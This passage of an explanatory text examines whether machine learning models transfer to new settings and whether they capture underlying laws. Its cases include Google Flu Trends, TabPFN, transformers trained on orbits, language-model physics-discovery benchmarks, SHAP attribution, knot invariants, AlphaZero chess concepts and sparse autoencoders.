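Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate how many Americans were seeing doctors about flu-like illness. Its developers compared 50 million search terms with 1,152 data points from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public-health agency, and kept the terms that matched best. Some were bound to match by chance, like the 500 unrelated genes in the earlier example. The developers removed some obvious cases by hand, such as searches about high-school basketball, which is played in winter. But the system had still partly learned to detect winter, and it missed the 2009 swine flu pandemic, which arrived out of season.

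Google revised Flu Trends in 2009, but from August 2011 its estimates were too high in 100 of 108 weeks. In early 2013 they were more than double the CDC's figures. The average error of Flu Trends was more than 50% larger than that of a simple projection from the CDC's own reports, which arrive about two weeks late. The searches still contained useful information, since combining the projection with Flu Trends gave less than half the error of Flu Trends alone.

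Google probably caused much of the system's later error. In 2011 it began suggesting related searches, and in 2012 it began listing possible diagnoses for people who searched for symptoms such as a fever. Both changes would have led more healthy people to search for flu. Searches about flu treatments, and about how to tell flu from a cold, rose and fell with the system's errors, which fits this explanation but doesn't prove it. An engineer who knew about the changes might have predicted the problem, but no one could tell from the search counts alone why they had risen.

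### A limit on the error in a new setting

In 2010, Shai Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound on how badly a model can do when it moves from one setting, the source, to another, the target. For a model that sorts cases into two classes,

target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of cases the model gets wrong in the setting where it was trained, which a held-out test measures. The distance d depends on the set of rules the learning program could have chosen. Any two of these rules disagree at some rate in the source and at some rate in the target, and half of d is the largest difference between those two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest combined error, source plus target, that any single rule in the set achieves.

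Suppose a program can choose between only two rules for recognising cows, one based on grass and one on shape. Both are always right on the training photographs, so they never disagree there. In the new photographs, 40% of the animals stand on an unexpected background, so the rules disagree 40% of the time and ½d is 0.40. The shape rule makes no mistakes in either setting, so λ is 0. The bound for both rules is therefore 0 + 0.40 + 0 = 0.40. The grass rule is wrong on 40% of the new photographs and the shape rule is wrong on none, so the bound shows how high the error rate could be, but not whether a particular model's error rate will be that high.

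The sepsis model illustrates λ. If billing codes and clinical criteria disagreed about one patient in ten, and the two hospitals' patients were otherwise alike, any rule would misclassify each disputed patient under one of the two definitions. Its two error rates would therefore add up to at least 10%, however much more training data with billing codes was used.

A program can estimate d from unlabelled data by checking how different the new cases look, so it can warn people when a model is being used on unfamiliar cases. To estimate λ, it needs some labels or other knowledge from the new setting. For example, a hospital may change its definition of sepsis while its patients' measurements look the same as before. The bound is also often too loose to be useful for large neural networks, because a flexible model can choose among a vast number of rules, and some pair of them will usually disagree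 much more in one setting than in the other.

### Carrying an experimental result to a new population

The bound concerns predictions. Researchers have a similar problem with causal effects, for instance when they want to apply a clinical trial from one city in another. Pearl and Bareinboim (2014), in *External Validity*, worked out when this is legitimate. Their simplest example is a trial in Los Angeles whose results officials want to use in New York, where people are older on average. If z stands for age group and an asterisk marks New York, the formula is

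P*(y|do(x)) = Σ_z P(y|do(x), z) P*(z)

The formula multiplies the result for each age group in the Los Angeles trial by that group's share of New York's population, then adds up the products. The effect in New York is this total for people with the treatment minus the total for people without it.

Suppose the treatment raises the recovery rate by 10 percentage points in young people and by 30 in old people. If 80% of people in Los Angeles are young, the average effect there is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 30 = 14 points. If only 20% of people in New York are young, researchers can calculate, without repeating the trial, that the average effect there is 0.2 × 10 + 0.8 × 30 = 26 points.

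The calculation assumes that young New Yorkers respond to the treatment as young Angelenos do, and that the same is true of older people. This is a judgement about how the treatment works, and the trial can't confirm it because it included nobody from New York. Assuming that people in the two cities who share a characteristic will respond alike is reasonable for some characteristics and wrong for others. Pearl and Bareinboim show this with a version of the example in which nobody recorded age and skill in a language takes its place.

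Suppose that in Los Angeles all the young people score low on a language test and all the old people score high. The trial will then show an effect of 10 points among low scorers and 30 among high scorers. In New York, 80% of people score high. If that is because they are older, the formula correctly gives 26 points. But if New Yorkers learn the language sooner and the two cities have the same mix of ages, the true effect is 14 points, the same as in Los Angeles. The test scores are identical in both cases, so someone has to know why the two cities' scores differ to choose the right answer.

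Pearl and Bareinboim represent this knowledge in a causal diagram, marking each mechanism that might differ between the populations. The researcher assumes that unmarked mechanisms are the same in both. Given the diagram, an algorithm can decide whether the result carries over and find the right formula, even in cases too complicated to work out by eye. Software can therefore do all of the derivation, but the researcher must first add the marks, using knowledge of the two populations.

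### What the no-free-lunch theorem leaves open

If models fail because they were trained in only one setting, training them in many might help. People sometimes object that the no-free-lunch theorem, published by David Wolpert in 1996, rules out a learner that works well everywhere. According to the theorem, all learning algorithms have the same average error on cases outside their training data, if the average gives equal weight to every way the world could be.

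For example, suppose a program has to say whether each of two new patients has a disease. Either both have it, only the first does, only the second does, or neither does. If these four possibilities are equally likely whatever the earlier data showed, a program that answers "both" gets two, one, one and no patients right, an average of one. Every other answer has the same average.

But the four possibilities aren't equally likely in the real world. With 20 new patients there are more than a million possible combinations, and in almost all of them the disease has nothing to do with age, symptoms or anything else. Real diseases have causes, and similar patients tend to have similar illnesses. A learner with an inductive bias towards such regularities can do better than guessing in medicine, banking and astronomy. It does worse in imaginary worlds without regularities, but that doesn't matter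 in practice. So the theorem allows broad transfer, but it implies that any success must come from something the fields have in common. Experiments are needed to find out how much they have in common.

### One model for many tables

The X-ray study provides weak evidence that broader training can help. In Indiana, the network trained at both hospitals scored 0.815, against 0.756 for the one trained only at Mount Sinai and 0.725 for the one trained only at NIH. With so few cases of pneumonia, the difference could be due to chance. The study also showed how broader training can do harm, since identifying the hospital helped the network predict pneumonia only because the researchers had pooled two hospitals with different pneumonia rates.

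TabPFN, a foundation model for tables from the German company Prior Labs, is a much more ambitious attempt. Each table has one row per case and one column per measurement. *Tabular Foundation Models for Credit Risk Prediction* (2026) reports that nearly all versions of TabPFN learned from synthetic tables. The developers generate random structural causal models, like the one in the drug example, and produce a table from each. The network is trained to predict hidden values from the rest of the table. After a great many tables, it has learned a general method for making such predictions.

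TabPFN's parameters stay fixed when someone uses it on a real problem. The user gives it the rows with known answers and the rows to predict, and it returns predictions straight away. *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models* (2026) applied it, apparently for the first time, to energetic materials, the class that includes explosives. Without further training, TabPFN made its predictions in a fraction of the time needed to tune and fit XGBoost, a popular program based on decision trees.

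The first TabPFN could handle 1,000 rows, and the current version, which Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) introduced in September, handles a million. It takes a fifth as long as AutoGluon, a system that tunes and combines many models, and beats it by 130 Elo points on TabArena, a set of 51 standard datasets. That lead corresponds to winning about 68% of the time. Decision trees had been the default for tables for decades, so this result is good evidence that tables from unrelated fields share enough structure for one model to use.

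TabPFN, however, transfers a way of learning rather than a finding, so it still needs rows with known answers from each new problem. With it, the astronomers who built the guide-star catalogue might have been able to skip designing new decision trees, but they would still have had to label stars by hand. Success on many kinds of table also does not show that a model trained on one hospital's patients will work at another hospital.

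*Beyond IID* tested that with 142 real datasets and 11 models, including three foundation models. In its grouped tests, a model had to make predictions for a group missing from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Overall, at least one foundation model was clearly the best on half of the datasets and matched the best rival on another fifth. The foundation models fell behind the older methods mainly when a dataset had more than 100,000 rows or when the test involved new groups. Several of the researchers work for Prior Labs, which makes a result unfavourable to its product more believable. However, the way they prepared grouped data put one TabPFN version at a disadvantage, so the true gap may have been smaller.

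TabPFN-3.5 narrowed the gap three months later. It ranks first overall on the same benchmark, but carefully tuned older types of neural network still do better on new groups, later time periods and very large tables. On tables of up to 100,000 rows, TabPFN-3.5 matches the best competing models on new groups and later periods. Prior Labs ran these tests itself and, for some datasets, included each row's group in TabPFN's input. The original benchmark did not, so the results are not fully comparable.

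It is hard to say how much of this progress came from scaling. TabPFN-3.5 has about four times as many parameters as its predecessor, but Prior Labs also changed how the network reads numbers and added more grouped data to the synthetic tables. For the last change, people noticed a weakness and added the missing variety to the training data, much as they might add photographs of cows on beaches.

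### Time series and physical simulations

A time series is a sequence of measurements over time, such as daily sales. Forecasting one tests TabPFN's breadth because its designers built it for ordinary tables. Prior Labs reports that the general TabPFN-3.5, with no extra training on time series, beats the company's earlier specialised forecasting model on the fev-bench benchmark, although that earlier model was not necessarily the best forecaster available.

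Polymathic AI, a research group that builds foundation models for science, has tried something similar with physics. Its model Walrus, released in November 2025, learned from simulations of 19 kinds of physical system, including some from astrophysics, earth science, plasma physics and acoustics. It can, for instance, predict the next snapshots of a moving fluid from a few earlier ones. After some further training on a new system, Walrus made better forecasts than earlier foundation models over short and long periods.

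That suggests that training on one kind of flow helps with another, which is plausible because many of these systems obey similar equations. But beating other general models is easier than beating the best specialist model for each system, and Walrus needed examples of the new system before it could beat the general models. Good forecasts also don't show that a model has learned the equations themselves. In experiments with simulated orbits, a network could predict a planet's path without learning the law of gravity.

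## Does accurate prediction show that a model has found the underlying law?

There are two quite different ways to predict a planet's path. In the early 17th century, Johannes Kepler found that each planet follows an ellipse, a slightly flattened circle, with the sun a little off-centre. An astronomer can fit an ellipse to a planet's past positions and then continue along the curve. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force. Any two bodies attract each other with the force

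F = G m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. The force changes a planet's velocity from moment to moment, and adding up the changes gives its path.

An ellipse fitted to Mars's past positions and Newton's law of gravity can both forecast where Mars will be next year, but only Newton's law, which interprets the pattern in terms of force, transfers to new problems. If Earth's orbit were a perfect circle and the sun suddenly lost half its mass, continuing the old curve would bring Earth back to the same place a year later. By Newton's law, Earth would never return, because its orbital speed would equal the escape speed from the lighter sun. The same law also covers comets, moons and spacecraft.

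### A network that predicts orbits

Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested whether a network trained only to predict orbits would get from Kepler's laws of planetary motion to Newton's law of gravitation. They simulated ten million solar systems, each with a star and up to ten planets, and recorded 1,000 observations from each. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that each position became a pair of symbols. They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, to predict the next symbol. It had 109 million parameters, about as many as an early GPT model.

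The transformer's forecasts were very accurate, even for solar systems it had never seen. Its R² on those systems was above 0.9999, where 1 means perfect predictions and 0 means predictions no better than always guessing the average. When it predicted a hundred steps ahead, its average squared error was about a thousandth of the error from assuming that the planet hadn't moved.

Vafa and colleagues then fine-tuned the network, which means they trained it a little further on a new task. They gave it the true force on each planet at 1% of the points along the orbits of our solar system and had it predict the force at the rest. Its predictions were poor. They then fine-tuned the network on thousands of simulated systems to predict only the strength of the force, and looked for a formula that matched its predictions.

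### Finding a formula with symbolic regression

Ordinary regression adjusts the constants in a formula that a person has chosen. Symbolic regression also varies the formula. PySR, the program Vafa and colleagues used, builds formulas from variables, constants and a short list of operations, such as addition, multiplication and sine. It keeps the formulas that fit well and alters them to make new candidates.

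A long enough formula can fit almost any data, so the program also has to reward simplicity. One way is to divide the improvement in fit by the number of symbols added. Suppose the best formula with five symbols has an error of 0.40, the best with seven has 0.04 and the best with twelve has 0.039. The first two added symbols reduce the error by an average of 0.18 each, and the next five by an average of 0.0002 each, so the program should choose the formula with seven.

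Some other methods choose from a fixed set of terms, according to *Celestial Machine Learning* (2023), which applied a program called AI Feynman to the orbit of Mars. AI Feynman uses a neural network to look for properties such as symmetry, which let it split a hard search into easier ones.

When Vafa and colleagues ran PySR on five samples of the transformer's force predictions, they got five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One made the force proportional to cos(cos(2.19 × m₁)), which leaves out distance. As a check, they gave a simple program the true masses, positions and velocities, and had it copy the answers from the two most similar known cases. PySR recovered Newton's law from that program's predictions all five times, so the task was feasible.

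Symbolic regression always returns a formula, even for predictions that follow no simple rule, so the five formulas do not show that the network contains five theories of gravity. But if the transformer had been using Newton's law to calculate the forces, symbolic regression should have found that law.

### The inductive bias probe

Forces might have been an unrepresentative task, so Vafa and colleagues devised a more general test, the inductive bias probe. It examines what kinds of rule a network tends to learn from only a few examples of a new task. If the network has learned what matters about a solar system, those rules should depend on the masses, positions and velocities.

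The probe is easiest to follow in a smaller case, where someone walks along a line of five positions, starting at the first. Each move is a step right, a step left or a pause. The moves "right, right, left" and "right, pause" both end at the second position. Vafa and colleagues trained networks to predict the next move, and every network's top prediction was always a legal one. They then applied the probe:

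1. Label each of the five positions 0 or 1 at random.
2. Take 100 sequences of moves and give each one the label of the position where it ends.
3. Fine-tune a copy of the network on these examples, then have it label new sequences.
4. Repeat with 100 sets of random labels, using a fresh copy each time.
5. Compare the answers for pairs of new sequences.

One score measures how consistently the network gives the same answer to two sequences that end at the same position. The other measures how well it separates sequences that end at different positions. On both, 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative. A network that gave every sequence the same answer would score 1 on the first and 0 on the second.

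The team also used the board game Othello, in which two players place tiles on an 8 × 8 board. The networks received only lists of moves from 20 million games, and the state they had to learn was the arrangement of tiles. The table includes two other network designs, an LSTM and Mamba-2, which process a sequence one symbol at a time and keep a running memory.

| Network | Line: same position, same answer | Line: different position, different answer | Othello: same board, same answer | Othello: different board, different answer |
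|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 0.61 |
| Mamba-2 | 0.62 | 0.86 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The transformer's top prediction in Othello was legal 99.9% of the time, so these scores are surprisingly low. The networks seem to have lumped together different boards that allow the same next moves. When the team fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong one with exactly the right set of legal moves. Grouping boards this way is a shortcut, since a program that only has to predict the next move can ignore everything about the board except which moves are legal.

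A shortcut can still be useful. After fine-tuning, the transformer correctly identified which player had more tiles 95.6% of the time, compared with 75.4% for an identical network that had not been trained on the games. Networks with better probe scores generally did better on new tasks like this one, although the strength of the link varied considerably by task.

For orbits, the probe compares degrees of similarity, because masses, positions and velocities vary continuously. The transformer's outputs were often similar for very different states and different for similar ones. A version trained on simpler systems, with two bodies of comparable mass, did no better.

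### Three design changes

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure to the transformer's poor map of space. Its designers had made each of the 7,000 bins a separate symbol, represented by a list of numbers that started out random. These starting numbers did not indicate that bin 3,000 was next to bin 3,001, so the network had to learn the order of the bins from the data.

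Liu and colleagues measured how well the network had encoded position with a linear probe, which tries to calculate a known quantity as a weighted sum of the numbers inside a network. The probe recovered position with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four fuzzy clouds. Positions this blurred don't give the planet's distance from the sun, which the network needs to calculate the force.

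Liu and colleagues first fed in the coordinates as ordinary numbers, so that nearby points were similar from the start. Vafa and colleagues had found that this worked worse than bins. The network uses each predicted position to predict the next, so small errors grow, and the simulated planet often fell into the sun or flew away. To correct this, Liu and colleagues also added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to recover from slightly wrong inputs. With a suitable amount of noise, ordinary numbers worked better than bins at every dataset size they tried.

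The network now predicted well, but it still didn't work like Newton. The third change was to shorten its attention window, the number of past positions it can use. Newton's law needs only two:

next position ≈ 2 × current position − previous position + acceleration × (time step)²

In the simulation's units, the sun's pull gives a planet at distance 1 an acceleration of 1, and the time step is 0.2. Suppose a planet on a circular orbit has moved from (0.980, −0.199) to (1, 0), with the sun at (0, 0). Its acceleration is (−1, 0), so the next position is (2 − 0.980 − 0.04, 0.199), or (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

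With a window of two positions, linear probes recovered the force with an R² of about 0.999 and the dimensions of the ellipse with an R² of about 0.9. With a window of 100, the scores were about 0.9 for the force and 0.998 for the ellipse. As the window grew between these lengths, the network's internal representation moved steadily closer to Kepler's description of the orbit as an ellipse.

The network with the long window also made more accurate forecasts, probably because fitting a curve to 100 points averages out the noise. In this case, choosing the model with the best predictions would have meant choosing the one less like Newton's law.

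The result has weaknesses as evidence that the short-window network had found Newton's law. A network given only two positions can hardly predict well without computing something equivalent to the force. A linear probe can also find a quantity that the network doesn't use. And Liu and colleagues didn't test whether the short-window network did better on new problems, which is the reason for wanting Newton's law.

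### Where more data and a wider network stopped helping

Liu and colleagues also measured how the map of space depends on the amount of data. They used simple waves in one dimension instead of orbits and found that

1 − R² ≈ 0.52 × D^(−1.15) × V^(1.33)

where D is the number of symbols in the training data and V is the number of bins. The left side is the error of the map. With sixteen times as many bins, the error grows by a factor of 16^1.33, or about 40. To bring it back down, D has to grow by a factor of 40^(1/1.15), or about 25. Finer bins therefore need more than a proportional increase in data.

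Widening the network by using a longer list of numbers for each bin stopped helping at about eight numbers per bin. In larger runs with 7,000 bins and up to 100 million training symbols, the gains from more data slowed markedly, and increasing the width from 32 to 768 made little difference or made the results slightly worse. Reducing the number of bins to 128 helped much more, although bins that are too coarse make the forecasts less precise.

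The formula doesn't transfer well. For the 7,000 bins and 20 billion symbols of the original orbit study, it predicts an error of about one ten-millionth, but the measured error was 0.14. This mismatch is not surprising, because the formula came from a tiny network and at most 1,024 bins. But it means the formula is not a reliable way to calculate how much data would have fixed the original transformer.

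In the lay summary of its conference version, *From Kepler to Newton* concludes that the key is "not providing more data or larger models" but a few simple assumptions. That seems right for more data of the same kind. But all the simulated planets moved in ellipses around a sun of the same mass, so a network could predict their motion just as well by fitting ellipses as by learning Newton's laws. In *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?*, a blog post about the paper, Liu suggests more varied tasks as another remedy, because fitting ellipses doesn't work for chaotic motion, where Newton's laws still apply. This is plausible, and it fits Butkus and Kriegeskorte's success in training a small network on many different causal systems. Nobody appears to have tried it on the orbit problem.

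Liu also warns against giving every model a short window. A video generator, for example, has to remember what was in a room several minutes ago. He would rather have some parts of a network look only at the recent past while others look further back.

### Systems with physics built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues had already recovered Newton's law of gravitation by building much more physics into their network. *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning* (2022) used 30 years of NASA data on 31 bodies, including the sun, the planets and the larger moons. The network calculated a force between each pair of bodies and applied it to the two in opposite directions, as Newton's third law requires. It then divided the total force on each body by a learned number to get the body's acceleration. By Newton's second law, F = ma, that number is the body's mass.

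Once the network could predict accelerations, the team ran symbolic regression on the part that calculated the force. PySR tested more than 100 million formulas, and the best-scoring one had the form of Newton's law of gravity. The masses the network had learned were off by 9.1% on average. When the team replaced the network's force calculation with the formula and estimated the masses again, the error fell to 1.6%. The formula also predicted orbits much better than the original network, whose forecasts began to drift after a few months.

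The two stages were necessary because searching for the formula directly in the orbits would have taken far too long. *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020) likewise argues that, for similar problems, the search becomes feasible only after a network has split the problem into parts.

Lemos and colleagues openly state that they assumed Newton's second and third laws, assumed that physics is the same in every place and direction, and gave the model distances on a logarithmic scale. They don't think anyone can discover a theory without some assumptions, and they present their method as a tool for scientists. It is useful when a piece of a law is missing, but someone must already know the law's general form.

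A looser assumption can also work, though less precisely. *LaWM* (2026) describes a model that learns from real video and incorporates the principle of least action, a general rule from which physicists can derive the equations of motion for many systems. The model was given no physical quantities, but the accelerations it learned for ramps had a correlation of 0.72 with the steepness of the slope, where 1 is perfect. For pendulums, the squared frequency it learned had a correlation of only 0.54 with the value set by gravity and the pendulum's length.

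### Laws learned without being built in

The best evidence against the pessimistic reading of the orbit studies comes from *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?* (2026). Li, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned six image-to-video models on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake, training them only to match the clips.

The researchers then had each model continue the motion of an object released from one side, with no earthquake. A real pendulum takes 7.1% longer to swing back and forth from 60° than from 10°, but the simplified equation in school textbooks gives the same time for both. This effect made up less than 1% of the squared movement in the training clips, yet five of the six models reproduced it. The most accurate model, Wan, also responded correctly in 60 of 63 tests in which the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking partway through.

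But most of the models needed two seconds of motion first. Given only a still image of the object at 60°, Wan made it swing properly in three out of four runs, and the other five models failed. One model left the object hanging in the air, but made it swing at once when given the two seconds of motion. So it had learned how pendulums move but couldn't infer the starting conditions from one picture. The transformer in the first orbit study may have had a similar problem. Its map of space was so poor that it would have got the forces wrong whatever else it had learned.

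Li and colleagues count a law as learned if the motion a model produces obeys it in new cases, whatever happens inside the model. They didn't ask the models for a force or any other new quantity, so the models might still have failed the test that Vafa and colleagues set. But a model that correctly produces large swings after training mostly on small ones has done more than copy its training clips.

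Like accurate prediction, successful control doesn't show that a model has found the underlying law. *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models* (Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider, 2026) examines three systems that learn a world model and use it to choose actions. Two of them could swing up and balance a pole on a moving cart, working from camera images, even though their internal forecasts went wrong within a few steps. When the researchers made one of the two, TD-MPC2, plan with its world model alone, its performance fell sharply. Other parts of the system, which had learned directly which actions earn rewards, had been compensating for the bad forecasts. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present these results as counterexamples and don't claim that every such system has the same fault.

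### Do the orbit results apply to language models?

The networks in the orbit studies were small and were trained only on positions. A large language model's training data includes Newton's law many times, along with explanations and worked examples, so the studies don't show that such a model can't use the law. Liu and colleagues also chose a window of two because they knew that Newton's law needs two positions, and they knew which quantities to look for inside the network. Someone looking for an unknown law wouldn't know either of these things.

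Vafa and colleagues ran a small test on three language models: o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. For each of five simulated solar systems, each model received 450 positions and the strength of the force at ten of those positions, and had to fill in the other 440 values. The researchers described the planet and the sun in the prompt but didn't mention that the values were forces. Most of the answers were poor, even though these models could state Newton's law. All three models are now old, and the result may only mean that they didn't recognise the values as forces.

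A better test is to change the laws of physics so that a model can't rely on what it has read. *Model Discovery Agent* (2026) describes one such benchmark, NewtonBench, which has 324 tasks based on altered versions of known laws. Wiemann, Smith and colleagues (2026) went further in *DiscoverPhysics*, building 22 simulated worlds with stranger physics, such as invisible particles or forces that reverse over time. An agent could place test particles and watch them move over several rounds. It then had to submit a written explanation and a program that predicted the motion. It passed if its prediction error was below 10% and another language model, using an expert's marking scheme, scored its explanation at least 0.9 out of 1.

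Claude Opus 4.7 passed 26% of the worlds on a single attempt and half of them with five attempts. GPT-5.5 made the most accurate predictions, with about a fifth of Opus's error, but passed 22% of the worlds on one attempt and 36% with five. Its predictions kept improving after four rounds of experiments, but its explanations didn't. Wiemann and colleagues think it tended to settle on a law early and then adjust the constants. Both models did worst in worlds with something hidden, such as invisible particles or an extra dimension.

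Those agents knew they were looking for a law. In *Can LLMs Uncover Hidden Physical Laws through Free Exploration?*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) put twelve newer models in a simulated room with balls and boxes and told them only to explore. The researchers changed one law of physics in 14 of the 15 versions of the room. A discovery counted if the agent described the law correctly and its experiments supported the description. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 16.7% of its runs in the altered rooms, and the other eleven models never succeeded.

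The models failed in different ways. Claude Opus 5 described the altered law correctly in 16.7% of runs, but its experiments never fully supported its reports. GPT-6 Astra nearly always had good evidence for its claims, but they were usually incomplete. In one room, for example, it found that two red balls attracted each other but not how the attraction depended on distance. In another, a red ball that drifted north stopped for a while whenever the agent pushed something, then started moving again. GPT-6 Astra set aside its planned tests to investigate and found the rule, while Gemini 3.7 Flash saw a similar restart and continued with its planned tests.

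Allowing GPT-6 Astra 500 turns instead of 100 didn't help, because it usually stopped after about 40. Letting it build its own instruments helped, since it succeeded in only 4.8% of runs without them. When the researchers told it to look for an altered law and gave it a clue about the room, its success rate rose to 28.6%.

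## Can an explanation be read out of a trained model?

Symbolic regression can turn a network's predictions into a formula, but only when the underlying rule is fairly short. To find out what a larger model has learned, researchers can instead measure how much each input affects the output or search the model's internal numbers for recurring patterns.

### Feature attribution

Feature attribution gives each input a share of the credit for a model's output. One common method, gradient saliency, calculates how much the output would change if an input changed slightly. Another is SHAP, which Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee introduced in 2017. It uses a rule that the economist Lloyd Shapley devised for dividing a team's winnings among its members. SHAP reveals the inputs one at a time, records how much each one changes the prediction, and averages those changes over every possible order.

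Suppose a model trained on pneumonia records predicts these risks of death, and the four kinds of patient are equally common:

| | Without asthma | With asthma |
|---|---|---|
| Young | 4% | 2% |
| Old | 20% | 10% |

The average prediction is 9%. To explain the 10% for an old patient with asthma, SHAP adds age and asthma in both orders and averages their effects. If age comes first, the prediction rises from 9% to 15%, the average for old patients, then falls to 10% when asthma is added, so age contributes +6 points and asthma −5. If asthma comes first, the prediction falls from 9% to 6%, the average for patients with asthma, then rises to 10% when age is added, so asthma contributes −3 and age +4. The averages are +5 for age and −4 for asthma, and 9 + 5 − 4 = 10.

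This describes the model correctly. But anyone who took it as a fact about medicine would think that asthma protects people from dying of pneumonia, the mistake the doctors caught in the 1990s. The calculation uses only the model's predictions, so it can't show that patients with asthma did better because they received intensive care.

Two equally accurate models can have opposite attributions. In the earlier cow example, a program that gave shape a weight of 0.9 and grass a weight of 0.1 was as accurate on the photographs as one with the weights reversed. Gradient saliency would return each program's weights, and neither result would show what makes an animal a cow.

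Attributions can still suggest where to look, and in one case they led mathematicians to a theorem.

### A theorem about knots

In mathematics, a knot is a closed loop in space, and two loops are the same knot if someone could bend one into the other without cutting it. Mathematicians tell knots apart using invariants, quantities that stay the same however the loop is bent. Some invariants are geometric, such as a kind of volume, and others are algebraic, such as a whole number called the signature. The two kinds come from different branches of mathematics. Davies, Veličković and colleagues (2021), in *Advancing mathematics by guiding human intuition with AI*, suspected an undiscovered connection between the geometric and algebraic invariants.

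The team generated about 2.7 million knots and trained a small neural network to predict each knot's signature from geometric measurements. In a held-out test, the network was right for 78% of the knots, compared with 25% for guessing, and was never off by more than 2. The signature was therefore probably related to the geometry. The team then used gradient saliency to pick out three measurements, all describing the geometry close to the knot, and a second network that received only those three was just as accurate.

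The mathematicians combined the three measurements into a new quantity, the natural slope. A simple linear model using the slope alone also reached 78%. They then conjectured that, for every hyperbolic knot (a class that includes most knots),

|2 × signature − slope| < c₁ × volume + c₂

where c₁ and c₂ are constants. The conjecture agreed with several large datasets, but it was false. The mathematicians disproved it themselves by constructing unusual knots from braids. They eventually proved that

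|2 × signature − slope| ≤ c × volume / (injectivity radius)³

The injectivity radius, which measures roughly how narrow the space around the knot becomes, had also scored fairly high in the attribution. The proof, in *The signature and cusp geometry of hyperbolic knots* (2021), relies on a theorem by Gordon and Litherland that lets mathematicians calculate the signature from any surface whose edge is the knot. The network was trained only on measurements, so it could not have supplied that step.

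*Deep Learning and Mathematical Intuition* (2021), a review of the project, argues that machine learning contributed only one fact, that three quantities largely predict the signature, and that deep learning usually has no advantage on this kind of problem. Both points seem fair, since a linear model matched the network once someone had thought of the slope. But specialists had long studied knots without noticing the connection, so it was valuable to learn which three quantities to examine.

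In a second project, Davies and colleagues used attribution on large graphs that arise in the study of symmetry. The network received the graphs without labels on their connections. When the mathematicians put the labels back, they saw that one type of connection was unusually common in the parts that mattered most to the predictions. This led them to a new way of dividing the graphs and a formula for the quantity they wanted. To make sense of the attribution, they again needed knowledge that wasn't in the network's input.

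### Chess concepts from AlphaZero

Unlike the knot researchers, who already had a name for every measurement they gave the network, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for ideas that might not have names. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, they studied AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any person.

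Before each move, AlphaZero searches through possible continuations. Schut and colleagues took the continuation it preferred and a worse one, and recorded the network's internal numbers, z, at each step of both. They then looked for a list of weights, v, that satisfied

v · z(preferred) ≥ v · z(worse)

at every step. The dot means multiplying each internal number by its weight and adding up the results. The method keeps the total size of the weights as small as possible, which makes most of them zero. The remaining weights represent a concept, something that was more present in the good plan than in the bad one. To find advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two strong versions of AlphaZero preferred different moves.

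The first filter tested whether a concept was teachable, and it removed 97.6% of the candidates. The researchers looked for an earlier version of AlphaZero that seldom chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept. They trained this version on some of the positions and tested it on others. As a control, they also trained it on random positions from AlphaZero's games, which helped much less.

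The second filter, for novelty, kept a concept only if patterns from AlphaZero's games could reconstruct the weights more accurately than patterns from human games. It removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, leaving about 17 of every 1,000 original candidates.

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then took part in a teaching experiment. Each player received three or four concepts, with about four puzzles per concept in each test. The players first solved puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles based on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

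| Player | Before studying | After studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 15 (47%) |

Altogether, the players' scores rose from 25% to 47%. They improved on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and got worse on two. An earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), gives the fourth player's final score as 44%, which would be seven out of 16.

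Schut and colleagues call this a proof of concept. Four players is a very small sample, and unlike the test with the AI student, this one had no comparison group that studied random positions. The second set of puzzles may have been easier, or the players may simply have learned to expect strange moves. The researchers think the latter is less likely for champions, who routinely look for unobvious ideas.

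In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop to a natural square. AlphaZero used the bishop to provoke a pawn move before retreating it to that same square. The pawn's advance weakened the black king enough for a later queen sacrifice to work. The grandmasters studied examples like this without labels or descriptions of the concepts. The researchers wrote some descriptions afterwards, but they admit that these may be incomplete and that it isn't obvious what the puzzles for a concept have in common. If the players did learn the concepts, they acquired knowledge from AlphaZero before anyone had fully interpreted it.

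### Sparse autoencoders

Researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for thousands of concepts at once. This second network is trained on the internal numbers of the model under study. For each input, it converts the list of internal numbers into a much longer list, then tries to rebuild the original list from the longer one. Training rewards accurate rebuilding but keeps nearly all the entries in the longer list at zero. Each entry is called a feature, and a feature is active when its entry isn't zero.

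Suppose a protein model uses two internal numbers for each amino acid, the building block of proteins. The autoencoder has three features: (1, 0) for binding a metal, (0, 1) for being buried inside the protein, and (1, 1) for being near the protein's end. The internal numbers (2, 2) could be twice the first feature plus twice the second, or twice the third. The autoencoder tends to use the third because that takes only one feature.

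This preference is reasonable if the model has to represent many more things than it has internal numbers, and only a few of those things apply to any one amino acid. But it is still an assumption, and here it would give the wrong answer for an amino acid that was both buried and bound to a metal.

The features also come without names. To name one, someone has to look at the inputs that activate it and work out what they have in common.

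### Matches with known biology

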